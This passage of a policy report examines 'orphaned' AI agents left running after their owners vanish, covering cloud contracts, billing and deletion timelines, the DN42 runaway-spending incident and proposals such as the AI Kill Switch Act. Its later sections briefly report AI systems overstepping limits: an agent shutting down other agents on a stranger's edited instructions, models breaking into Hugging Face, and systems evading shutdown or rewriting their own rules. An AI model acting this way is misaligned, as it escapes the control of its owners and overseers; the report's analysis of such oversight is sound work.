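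Hosts also have limited permission to look for orphans. Google can review a customer's data and applications when investigating a possible breach of its acceptable use policy, but the policy doesn't give it grounds to search accounts for owners who have died. Customers don't have to provide this information either. AWS requires each account to have a valid email address and a valid means of payment, and an orphan can have both for months. Google requires a company to report a change of control within 30 days, but doesn't require it to report that it is closing.

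These powers are also optional. AWS "may" suspend, but third parties can't require it to, because the agreement gives them no rights apart from some protection for AWS's and the customer's own staff and affiliates. If the supplier sent AWS a copy of the dissolution notice, AWS could suspend the agent immediately or do nothing. The contract therefore partly establishes the host's authority to suspend an agent, but whether the host has a duty to do so depends on the law.

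### Parler and the objection to private discretion

Many people object to hosts using even the powers they have, because this lets a handful of private companies decide, largely on their own judgement, who stays online. The agreements support this objection. AWS decides whether a ground for suspension applies, though it must be reasonable, and it can also terminate a customer's agreement without cause. If AWS wrongly cuts off a customer, its agreement excludes claims for lost profits and generally limits what it owes to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. For the coffee-parts firm's server, that would be at most $1,200.

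The best-known test of these powers is *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account because Parler had failed to deal with posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline within days, and Parler sued. It argued that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any breach, and that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a rival network and fellow AWS customer, to put it out of business.

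On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that AWS did not have to wait out the 30-day period, because the agreement also allowed it to suspend or terminate immediately on notice when a customer was in breach, and Parler had not denied that it was. She saw very little evidence of a conspiracy. She noted that Parler was not claiming a violation of the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government but not from private companies. Because Parler had asked for an emergency order before trial, she decided only that it was unlikely to win. Parler dropped the federal case that March and sued in state court.

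Critics can fairly take the Parler case as a warning, because a company with millions of users was offline within days and the court's reading of the contract gave it no quick way to get back online. But the ruling depended on a breach that Parler did not dispute. When an orphaned agent is paid for and causes no trouble, there is no such breach, so the case gives little support to a host that wants to suspend the agent immediately. The host would need something like AWS's ceased-to-operate clause, or would have to give 30 days' notice and wait.

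Defenders of the hosts reply that customers agreed to the terms and can move elsewhere. Parler did move, but even with staff and lawyers it took about five weeks to get back online with another host, in mid-February. The point about consent is weaker than it sounds, because nobody who clicks "accept" has negotiated anything, and AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version on its website. Anyone who keeps using the service accepts the change. Under a literal reading, the coffee-parts firm would have kept accepting new terms for ten months after it ceased to exist, because its agent was still using the server.

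This reply holds only in part for orphaned agents. The partners agreed, while they were still in business, that AWS could suspend them if they stopped operating, so a host that uses that clause is keeping to the agreement. But someone has to move the agent to another host. An heir who has never heard of the agent can't do that, and neither can a customer in hospital whom the host has wrongly presumed dead.

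That is a good reason to be wary of giving hosts a vague new power over customers who seem to be absent, but a weaker argument against a narrow power. Hosts already have the right to close any account on 30 days' notice. A clause that let them suspend an account only on good evidence that the customer had died or, if a company, dissolved, and required them to keep the data, would leave less to their judgement than that right does.

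## What happens when the bill goes unpaid

The host of almost any orphaned agent will eventually be able to suspend it for nonpayment. The host's billing system will register a failed charge even if the host doesn't know that the customer has died or dissolved. How soon a charge fails depends mainly on how much money the customer left behind.

### From failed payment to deletion at AWS

AWS bills monthly for services already used. Under its customer agreement, if the usual card fails, AWS may charge any other valid payment method on the account. If one of the coffee-parts partners had once added a personal card, the agent could keep running on that card after the firm's money was gone, though he might notice the charge on his statement.

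If no card works, AWS emails reminders. A staff member on AWS re:Post, the company's help forum, wrote in about 2023 that the emails are automatic but wouldn't say how many go out. AWS can suspend the account at any time in the month once a bill is unpaid. Until then, the server runs normally and charges keep adding up. In the coffee-parts case, the reminders would go to the mailbox that the agent reads.

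It is less clear what suspension does to a running agent. According to another forum answer, in AWS re:Post's *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, customers lose access to their data and servers, and any command they send to AWS fails. AWS keeps charging them and does not immediately delete the data or terminate the running servers. AWS uses "terminate" to mean destroying a virtual machine, whereas a stopped machine can start again, so the answer leaves open whether a suspended server stays on. The coffee-parts agent doesn't need to send AWS any commands to answer email, so if its server stayed on, it could keep working after the customer had lost control of it.

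Suspension also makes the agent harder to remove for anyone who discovers it late. AWS does not let customers delete anything in a suspended account, and its support staff can't do it for them. A former partner who wanted to delete the server would first have to pay the overdue balance. If he paid in full by credit card, services would resume automatically within a few minutes, which might restart the agent with a month of unread email in its inbox.

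AWS closes a suspended account if nobody reinstates it within 30 days. According to its help page for suspended accounts, updated in March 2026, the closure becomes permanent after another 60 days, and AWS then deletes the content. AWS's page about reopening accounts and its *Close an Amazon Web Services account* both allow 90 days from closure. Those pages mainly concern customers who close their own accounts, which might explain the difference, but AWS does not reconcile the two figures, so 60 days is the safer assumption for an heir.

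AWS has shortened the time between suspending an account and closing it permanently. Under guidance from AWS (2016), last updated in 2019, an account closed 90 days after suspension and closed permanently at 150 days. By about 2024, according to rules quoted in a reply in AWS re:Post's *how to open my terminated aws account*, an account closed after 30 days and closed permanently 90 days later. The same reply warned that AWS could delete resources at any time during suspension. As of March 2026, the total is 90 days.

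Closing the account should end the agent's work, since nobody can use the account's services without reopening it. New charges stop, but the customer still owes the old ones. The University of Iowa warns its staff that if a closed account is reopened, AWS will charge retroactively for any resources left in it.

Closing an account can also cut off a firm's email. If the customer registered its internet domain through AWS, AWS sends daily warnings for up to five days and then suspends the domain. It deletes the domain within 30 days or releases it to the registrar, depending on the registrar. AWS warns that if the account's own email address uses that domain, the customer can't recover the account without email or the domain without the account. Bounced email might be the first sign of trouble for people writing to the coffee-parts firm.

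Smaller hosts can be much quicker. Nexcess, a web host, suspends an account and takes its servers offline if payment has not arrived within 14 days of a past-due notice. It automatically terminates the account if an invoice stays unpaid for 28 days. Liquid Web has the same 28-day rule and permanently deletes all server data when it terminates an account. Storage companies may wait longer. Under Wasabi's *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, an account stays fully active for the first 30 days and is partially suspended from day 31. A customer who spent six weeks in hospital could return to an AWS or Wasabi account that needed only a payment, but at Liquid Web their data could already have been deleted.

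### When the coffee-parts agent would stop

Suppose the partners dissolve the firm on 1 January, leaving $4,000 on a prepaid card. The model provider sells credit in advance, and automatic top-ups take about $300 a month from the card. AWS, the host, charges $100 on the first of each month for the previous month.

By 1 November the model provider has charged 10 × $300 = $3,000 and AWS has charged 10 × $100 = $1,000, so the card is empty. The next top-up fails, and the model provider stops processing requests. The program still runs every thirty minutes but gets only errors. AWS doesn't notice until 1 December, when it tries to collect for November. The table assumes AWS suspends the account that day, the earliest likely date.

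| Date | Event | Is the agent working? | Are hosting charges adding up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The firm dissolves | Yes | Yes, and the card pays them |
| 1 November | The card is empty and the model provider stops answering | No, though its server is on | Yes |
| 1 December | AWS's charge fails and it suspends the account | No, though its server may still be on | Yes |
| 31 December | AWS closes the account | No | No, but the debt remains |
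| 1 March | AWS deletes the content, on the 60-day figure | No | No, but the debt remains |

The agent therefore stops trading ten months after the firm dissolved, and its records are gone after fourteen months. If the 90-day figure applies, the records last until 31 March. At Liquid Web, if the past-due notice went out on 1 December, the server would go offline around 15 December and the data would be gone by 29 December, just under a year after the dissolution.

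These dates depend on the billing arrangements. If the model provider billed monthly in arrears, the agent could go on ordering pump seals through November and leave a further $300 unpaid. A slow suspension would push all the dates back. The final deletion could also come at a bad time for a supplier in dispute with the former partners, because deleting the disk would erase the agent's instructions, notes and daily log. Logs that a customer has set up in CloudTrail, AWS's record of the commands given in an account, can survive permanent closure, but they would not contain the agent's emails.

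### Why payment says little about supervision

With $40,000 on the card instead of $4,000, the same agent could run for more than eight years without any closer supervision. How long an orphan lasts depends on its funds, whether or not it does any harm. If a stranger had talked the agent into sending fraudulent invoices in the first month, the billing system would not stop it. Meanwhile, a hobbyist's photo sorter could lose all its data within weeks because a bank froze its dead owner's card.

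Customers who are alive and solvent also pay for agents they are not watching. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes leaving OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on a computer at home during two weeks in Europe. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data. He had never limited the automatic top-ups, so OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than twenty times, and each successful charge kept the agent running. By the time he noticed, he had paid nearly $500, and OpenAI gave no refund.

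Larger organisations can miss much larger sums. Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* that the project, which used Anthropic's Claude to match information about authors with product listings, went 860% over budget and nobody noticed for five months. Jacobs relies on internal discussions reviewed by the *Financial Times*, and Amazon complained that outsiders were picking out small, isolated examples. Even so, the case shows that a company with staff, managers and accountants can still let an AI system run unchecked for months. A host that saw only that the bills were paid on time would not have known about the overspending.

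Cutting off customers who don't pay is a reasonable way for a host to avoid supplying servers for free, but it is an unreliable way to identify abandoned agents. It catches an abandoned agent that has money only after the money runs out. It can also cut off customers who check their agents every day but miss a payment because they changed banks or disputed an invoice.

### Agents that earn or hold their own money

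An agent with its own income might never miss a payment. The main documented example is Spore.fun, whose agents issue tokens. There appears to be no documented case of an agent that kept paying an ordinary cloud company after the company's customer was gone.

An agent with a crypto wallet would have difficulty paying its own hosting bill. Accounts at ordinary hosts belong to people or companies, and AWS collects mostly through cards and bank transfers. The agent would probably need an intermediary to turn its tokens into card payments, or a host that accepted tokens directly. Either firm could refuse, which would give one more company a way to stop the agent.

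An agent can support itself without a wallet, though. If the coffee-parts agent's customers paid into the bank account behind the firm's card, a profit of $400 a month would cover its running costs until the bank learned that the firm had been dissolved. The host's bill would go unpaid only then, so a host that waited for a missed payment would be relying on the bank to find out first.

### The $6,531 bill

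An agent can also run out of money very quickly. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 appeared on the code-hosting site of DN42, a volunteer network whose members practise the techniques that connect large internet networks. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked the administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Lan Tian, a DN42 member who was not running the agent, describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

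The agent had an AWS credential that was due to expire the following week, according to the opening message that Lan Tian reproduces. It used AWS to set up the machines for its scan. Members of the network baited it, tried to waste its AWS traffic, and set tarpits, which are traps that keep a language model busy with endless useless material. An orphaned agent that talks to the public could be treated the same way, with nobody to stop it.

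After about a day, the operator, who used the name JertLinc, stopped the agent. In a short message that Kelly quotes on the blog of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, the operator gave the reason as "the cost too high and much charges on card". An email to the network's mailing list about an hour later listed an AWS bill of $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in Ethereum. The operator blamed the agent for repeatedly deploying the same template, which created another set of servers and related services each time. In a remark quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the operator argued for a refund because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The operator later said that AWS had cut the bill to $1,894, a reduction of about 71%.

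Outsiders can't check much of this. Kelly points out that the original request sits behind a sign-in, the email is missing from the public archive, and the figures come from the operator. Lan Tian's post gives the total as both $6,531.30 and $6,531.10. Still, the operator gives a simple and believable reason for stopping the agent, which is that a person saw the charges on a credit card.

If the agent had been an orphan, nobody would have been reading the card statement. Charges at the DN42 rate would use up the coffee-parts firm's $4,000 in about fifteen hours, though the host might not collect that quickly. AWS normally bills monthly but can bill more often if it suspects fraud or thinks the customer may not pay. The expiring credential would have stopped the agent from ordering more machines after a week, but the machines already running would have stayed on.

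### What spending caps would do

A fast enough cap on cloud spending would have helped the DN42 operator. AWS Budgets, AWS's tool for tracking spending against a limit, updates its figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns that charges can arrive before the alert does. Kelly argues that this pace suits people, who add servers occasionally, better than agents, which can add them in a loop. Nobody knows whether the operator had set up any alerts, so the case is not evidence that AWS Budgets failed.

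Besides sending email, an AWS budget can automatically block the account from creating anything new once spending passes a threshold. A customer can also limit how many machines an account may run, or give the agent a credential that can't create machines. Both of these take effect when the agent makes its request, so they don't depend on billing figures. A limit at the model provider would not have prevented the problem, since the money went on servers, not model calls. By contrast, a provider-side limit on top-ups would have been enough for Albergotti's looping agent. Kelly recommends checking each action before the agent takes it, which is also what Waxell sells, but the point about matching the cap to the kind of spending doesn't depend on that recommendation.

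None of these controls would do much about the coffee-parts agent. A cap of $500 a month would never trigger, because the agent spends $400. A lower cap might stop it late in each month and let it restart the next month. A block on new servers would leave the existing one running. A cap on hosting costs would not limit purchases on credit, so the agent could order $10,000 of stock while spending its usual $100 at AWS.

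A cap on total spending would work better for orphaned agents than a monthly cap. If a customer prepays a fixed sum that no card can automatically top up, the agent stops when the money runs out unless a person adds more. With $800 on the card instead of $4,000, the coffee-parts agent would have stopped after two months. But customers would have to top up more often, and some would forget and lose a server they needed.

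### The Boudih account

In the summer of 2025, AWS shut down the account of a customer who was still around. Abdelkader Boudih, a software developer who maintains Ruby programming tools, had used AWS for ten years. For almost a year, a third party had paid his bill of about $200 a month, but it then disappeared, citing losses from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Boudih told his side under the pen name Seuros in *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning*.

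On 10 July, AWS asked Boudih for verification within five days. The form expired, and he contacted support on 14 July. A new form arrived on 20 July. He sent identification and a utility bill the next day, and AWS replied that it couldn't read the document. By his account, AWS terminated the account on 23 July. He asked repeatedly whether his data still existed, and on 29 July support told him that the resources had been terminated because he hadn't completed verification in time.

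The deletion was less complete than Seuros's title had announced. AWS restored the account on 6 August, after an employee named Tarus Balog took up the case. Seuros's follow-up, *AWS Restored My Account*, reports that his virtual servers had only been stopped. AWS had terminated his database, but a backup survived from 19 July, four days after the date on which support had said everything ended. He still lost some recent weeks of work. He had evidently also received a warning, although he says the first message landed among promotional emails and he found it by chance.

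Boudih and AWS disagree about the cause. In a statement reported in *AWS Data Crisis* (Hunt, 2025), an AWS spokesperson said that AWS had given advance warning and suspended the account under its standard security rules because it failed verification. The spokesperson denied any system error or accident. Boudih quotes Balog as explaining that taking on a payer had linked the two customers' resources, so Boudih's were affected when the payer stopped paying. Both accounts could be true if the payer's trouble prompted the verification request. Boudih also repeated a claim, from someone presenting themselves as an AWS insider, that a botched test had deleted low-activity accounts. He said he couldn't prove it, and it is weak evidence.

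The customer had his own card on file throughout. He says AWS refused to switch to it on privacy grounds, although its agreement allows it to charge another valid payment method on an account. AWS shut the account down thirteen days after requesting verification, whereas its timetable for unpaid bills allows at least 90 days between suspension and permanent loss.

The coffee-parts firm is almost the reverse case. The money is still there but the customer is gone, so the agent would have stayed online all summer unless someone asked it to verify the account with a document such as a utility bill. Such a request would probably have stopped it, because an agent can't easily produce a living partner's identity papers. Boudih did produce his identity papers, however, and AWS still shut him out.

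## Proposals to make compute providers enforcers of AI rules

A host's contract allows it to stop an orphaned agent but doesn't require it to, and the host has little reason to look for one while its bills are being paid. Some researchers and legislators want compute providers, or the firms that run AI models, to help enforce public rules on AI. Their proposals mostly target very powerful models, so they fit the coffee-parts agent badly, but parts of them could apply to orphaned agents.

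### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a regulator could work through large cloud companies instead of dealing with each AI developer separately. Developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many rent them from a few of these companies. Governments already regulate this way through banks, which must identify customers and block illicit payments, and airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse some of them boarding. The paper gives compute providers four roles.

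As securers, providers protect the models and data on their machines from theft. This role relies more on locks, guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware than on information about customers. Heim and colleagues think current protection is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves if customers also do their part, but not against expert attackers backed by a government.

As record keepers, providers would preserve information they mostly already collect for billing, such as customers' names, addresses, card details, the network addresses they sign in from, the hardware they order and the hours they use it. Regulators could use these records to track trends in AI development and to find out who was responsible for an accident. If the coffee-parts agent caused a serious loss, an investigator might be able to trace it to the two partners through these records.

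As verifiers, providers would check what customers tell them, starting with customers' identities. A provider can also estimate a customer's type of work from the number and type of chips, their power use, how busy they are and how much data passes between machines. Training a large model, for example, keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and sends little data outside. Software has sorted AI workloads by type with 95% accuracy on research data. According to the paper, a 5% error rate may be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator, and customers' real work varies more than researchers' test runs.

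The provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of top speed they reached. A customer who runs 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, at half speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) would use 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,600,000 × 0.5, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is just over 1% of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold that a 2023 US executive order set for training a model.

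Providers can't currently verify finer details, such as which data a customer used for training, without reading the customer's code or files. The paper rejects that kind of access and expresses hope that protected areas inside newer chips will eventually let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest.

As enforcers, providers would refuse chips to a developer who lacked a required approval, slow down suspicious work during an investigation, or cut the customer off. Providers can easily close a whole account, and often do. Stopping one model within an account is harder because the provider would first have to see what the customer is running. Heim and colleagues also want formal rules on when a provider may cut off a developer, and a process for appeals.

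They point out that a provider could enforce rules using outside information, such as a tip from the police. This would help with orphaned agents, because a supplier, an executor or a company registrar will often know that a customer has died or closed down long before the host does.

### Thresholds that miss small agents

A scheme designed to detect huge amounts of computing would miss the coffee-parts agent. The agent's own server does very little computing, and one small firm's requests are a tiny part of the load on the model provider's chips.

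Heim and colleagues want rules only for the few large companies that can build or run frontier models. They exclude small customers partly to keep the burden low and partly because privacy law protects individuals more strictly than companies. Their definition of a compute provider also excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. They offer the plan as a starting point for debate and expect it to work best against risks from large-scale training and use. It could become less effective even there if developers learned to build powerful models with less computing power.

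The paper comes closer to addressing orphaned agents when it discusses AI systems already in use. It suggests that regulators could set thresholds for these systems based on their access to the outside world and how far they can act without direct supervision, as well as their scale. An orphaned agent has no supervision, so it ought to qualify.

The difficulty is that a host can measure electricity and chip use but not supervision. It could ask customers to declare that a server runs an agent and to name the person in charge, much as Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing. But the coffee-parts partners could have made a truthful declaration when they opened the account, and nobody would have withdrawn it when they dissolved the firm.

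A lower threshold would also undermine the paper's main answer to another objection, that regulation gives more power to a few large firms. The paper accepts that compliance costs could keep small competitors out and strengthen the biggest cloud companies. It expects the effect to be limited because its rules would apply only to providers with very large AI facilities and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. If the rules covered every server that might run an agent, a web host with five employees would need the same checks as Amazon. Large companies could spread the cost over millions of customers, but some small hosts would probably leave the business.

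Critics who object to private companies deciding who stays online would have a further reason to worry, because governments would now direct those decisions. To keep the providers honest, Heim and colleagues propose spot checks, whistleblower protection and possibly licences. They are especially concerned about companies that both develop AI and own the data centres, because they would be policing themselves.

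### Checking who customers are

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for compute providers. Such rules, borrowed from banking, require companies to identify and verify their customers. Egan and Heim's rules would apply to customers who use computing on a large scale. They also wanted an international body to keep countries' rules consistent, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering.

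In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned or controlled it, and to report foreign customers who trained models above the 10²⁶ threshold. The government could have made a provider restrict an account, or a whole country's access, where foreigners had a record of using American servers for cyberattacks. Critics said that checking all foreign customers would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

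The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order that he left in place, so the department could in principle return to them. It appears not to have issued a final rule since.

Even a strict check at sign-up shows only that the customer existed that day. If the coffee-parts partners had supplied passports and a company registration when they opened their account, the host's file would have looked the same after the firm dissolved on 1 January. The American rule would not have required an American firm to supply even these documents.

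The information could still let the host check a company register each month, at least for customers listed in one. If the register showed the dissolution promptly, the host would learn of it on 1 February, nine months before the firm's money ran out.

Asking customers to prove their identity again every year would cover more of them, including hobbyists, but more slowly. If the coffee-parts account had opened in June, the next request would arrive five months after the firm closed. Such requests can also go wrong, as when AWS shut Boudih out after he had sent his documents. Heim and colleagues add that some websites already claim to use AI to make convincing photographs of fake identity documents, so a check that stops an abandoned agent today may be easier to pass in a few years.

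### Moving to another host or country

If one country makes its compute providers check customers more closely, some customers may leave for another. Heim and colleagues consider this a serious threat to their plan, because people can rent computers from anywhere and some governments may keep their rules loose to attract business, as Ireland did by keeping corporate taxes low. They suggest that countries could form a club and sell the most advanced chips only to places that adopt its rules. This would work only while the club's members led in making such chips, and it could hurt the American chip industry.

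Developers of very large models would find it hard to avoid a computing threshold by splitting training among providers. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold were set just above what today's models use, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under it. Few companies can supply even a tenth of that computing.

A small agent can move much more easily. Any web host with a $100-a-month server could run the coffee-parts program, and a ban on selling advanced chips would not affect a server that uses none. Someone who wanted to run an agent unsupervised could choose a host with loose rules from the start.

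However, most people who die or close a business are not trying to avoid a rule, and they can't move the agent once they are gone. Displacement is therefore a good reason to doubt that hosts in one country could end unsupervised agents, but a weaker objection to a modest rule for agents that people leave behind by accident.

### California's duty on computing clusters

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have put a direct duty on some compute providers. It required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". Perez explains that this covered the training of a model, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers also had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

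SB 1047 would have extended the shutdown requirement to operators of computing clusters, large groups of linked machines suitable for training AI. When a customer used enough computing to train a model the bill covered, the operator would have had to identify the customer, keep records, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using to train or run models. These duties resembled the roles of record keeper, verifier and enforcer in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

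If a start-up had rented thousands of chips to run its own large model for a fleet of agents and then collapsed, the cluster's operator would, under SB 1047, have known who the customer was and been able to stop the whole fleet. The coffee-parts server would have been far below the bill's threshold.

SB 1047 also required covered providers to have a means of stopping the machines, but not to use it when a customer disappears. The host of an ordinary server can already turn it off, so extending this requirement to small hosts would have added little. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

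### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems.

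The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies only to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, or something that incorporates one. The company must also offer that technology to others, for example through a programming interface or a hosted service. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

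Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident or of breaking the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

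The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. A covered incident is one in which an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario". The term also covers unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The response would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn affected users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied.

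A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of its issuance. After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Minor or technical breaches would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

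By 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu was urging Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to press for it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November.

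#### Would it cover the host of a plain server?

A company that only rents out servers would almost certainly fall outside the bill. The coffee-parts host charges $100 a month for the server that runs its customer's program. It doesn't offer the AI model to anybody or earn income from it. Perez reads the bill the same way and notes that its orders go to the firm operating the AI system, not to compute providers.

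The bill could cover a large cloud company that also sold access to leading models and earned enough from them. Its duties would concern those models, so it would have to be able to cut off a customer's access to a model, but not to switch off an ordinary server the customer rented from another part of the business.

The bill lets the Secretary revise the definitions by rule, first within 90 days and then every year. A future Secretary could try to extend them to hosts, but would have to consider the burden on small businesses. A host might also persuade a court that Congress had not meant the law to cover ordinary server rental.

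#### Would an orphaned agent be out of control?

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a covered system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The coffee-parts agent is answering emails and ordering pump seals, as the partners set it up to do. If their original intention counts, its work in October is not a loss of control, even though the firm closed in January.

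A lawyer could reply that the partners no longer intend the agent to place orders, since each believes the other switched it off. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the bill's examples well. They include an AI system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission, undermines a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own model. In each example, the system goes against somebody's wishes or controls, whereas the coffee-parts agent is following old instructions that nobody has cancelled.

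The bill also leaves "operator" undefined. If the operator is the model provider and not the coffee-parts firm, it has not vanished and presumably still intends its model to serve paying customers.

The answer could change if a stranger took over the agent. In the laboratory study, Ash tried to shut down other agents after a non-owner edited a document that Ash had agreed to follow. An orphaned agent that did this would be pursuing a goal its owner never chose. A much smaller change might also count, because the list includes changing "operational rules" without the developer's or operator's authorisation, and agents like those in the laboratory can rewrite their own instructions. If the coffee-parts agent raised its standard order from 200 seals to 300, nobody would be left to authorise the change. The requirement of a proportionate response would discourage the Secretary of Homeland Security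 from intervening in a case that minor.

Even then, the Secretary's order would go to the model provider, and the program would stay on its server.

#### What critics say

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the legal requirements and then stop competing on safety.

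He may be right about speed, at least for attacks that last hours, but an orphaned agent can run for months, so a slow procedure would still be worth having. His point about minimum standards is more troubling here, because a model provider could build every control the bill requires without ever checking whether its customers are still there.

The bill excludes incidents during testing, so it might not cover the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model.

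### Duties for every firm that can stop an agent

Perez wants the law to cover more firms than the AI Kill Switch Act would. Every party that controls one of the six places where someone can halt an agent would have to maintain the ability to halt it there, and do so when ordered. The duty would therefore apply to hosts as well as model providers. Perez argues that this matters because the party able to stop an agent may not be the one with legal authority to order a stop.

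He also proposes an emergency power over infrastructure firms, including compute providers, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. A government agency could order these firms to interrupt a specific activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, set conditions for restarting and expire after a short time unless the agency showed it was still necessary. Those affected could obtain a prompt review. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident, and its orders have no expiry date.

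The emergency power would be of little use against an orphaned agent that only answers questions about gaskets, because that does not threaten serious harm. If somebody hijacked the agent to attack a hospital's computers, the agency could order the host to stop the server without having to show who owned it.

Another part of Perez's plan could be more useful in ordinary cases. Before an agent starts work, the firms whose help would be needed to stop it would have to agree on how they would do so. He has dangerous systems in mind, but the same agreement could cover a customer that has gone missing. The coffee-parts partners could have named their accountant as a contact and agreed that, if she reported that the firm had closed, the host would stop the server and the model provider would refuse the agent's calls. A one-page form would be enough for a small shop, since a long plan would cost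 more than the agent is worth.

He also wants some actions to take effect only after a delay, so that an authorised person can step in. For example, a bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable for a while. A delay alone would not stop an orphaned agent, because nobody is there to object before the transfer goes through. Large orders would instead have to lapse unless a person approved them.

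### Permission that expires

Processors that need regular permission to keep working would stop without it, so a regulator would not have to notice a problem and send a stop order. In one version, a secure component in the chip checks for a licence key that somebody has to renew. In another, the chip's built-in software periodically needs approval from the manufacturer or a regulator. Perez points out that much depends on who decides whether to renew permission and what evidence they have.

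Chips like these could not single out the coffee-parts agent, but the same principle could apply to the customer's account. The agent's host could require a person at the firm to confirm every 90 days that someone was still in charge. If a partner last did this on 15 December, the permission would expire on 15 March. The agent would then stop about seven and a half months before the money ran out, even if the host never learned that the firm had dissolved. This suits a forgotten agent better than any of the rules about large models.

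It would also cause trouble for people who are still around. Someone whose server makes nightly backups might miss the request and discover a month later that the backups had stopped. A rule could exempt servers that don't run agents, but the host would have to rely on customers to say which ones do, and a customer could avoid the requests by calling an agent a backup program.

### The Conficker coalition

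Hosts could adopt arrangements like these without waiting for a law, but voluntary cooperation has limits. Perez uses the example of Conficker, a worm that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Infected machines looked for new instructions at a changing list of internet addresses, so blocking those addresses required help from the organisations that manage them. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the domain name system, brought together antivirus companies, internet service providers, and the registries and registrars that handle domain names.

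The coalition had no power over its members. One participant said later that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

An agent on a single rented server is relatively easy to stop, because its host can act without anyone else's agreement. Stopping it becomes harder if it has copies at several hosts, or if the firms supplying it are in different countries. One host could shut down its copy while another did nothing. The firms might also need to share information about the customer, which raises privacy problems and, if they are competitors, possibly competition law problems.

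Conficker's opponents had a shared reason to cooperate, since a worm on millions of machines threatened all of their customers. An orphaned agent that answers emails and pays its bills doesn't threaten its host. If a voluntary scheme asked hosts to suspend such agents, those that took part would lose the rent, while a host that ignored it would keep collecting its $100 a month.

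## Whether the law obliges a host to act, or forbids it

A host with a contractual right to stop an orphaned agent can usually choose to leave it running. Most laws that could require the host to stop it concern illegal conduct, and answering emails for a firm that has closed is seldom illegal in itself. Other laws limit which customer data the host may look at and when it may cut a customer off.

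### Knowledge of illegality under the Digital Services Act

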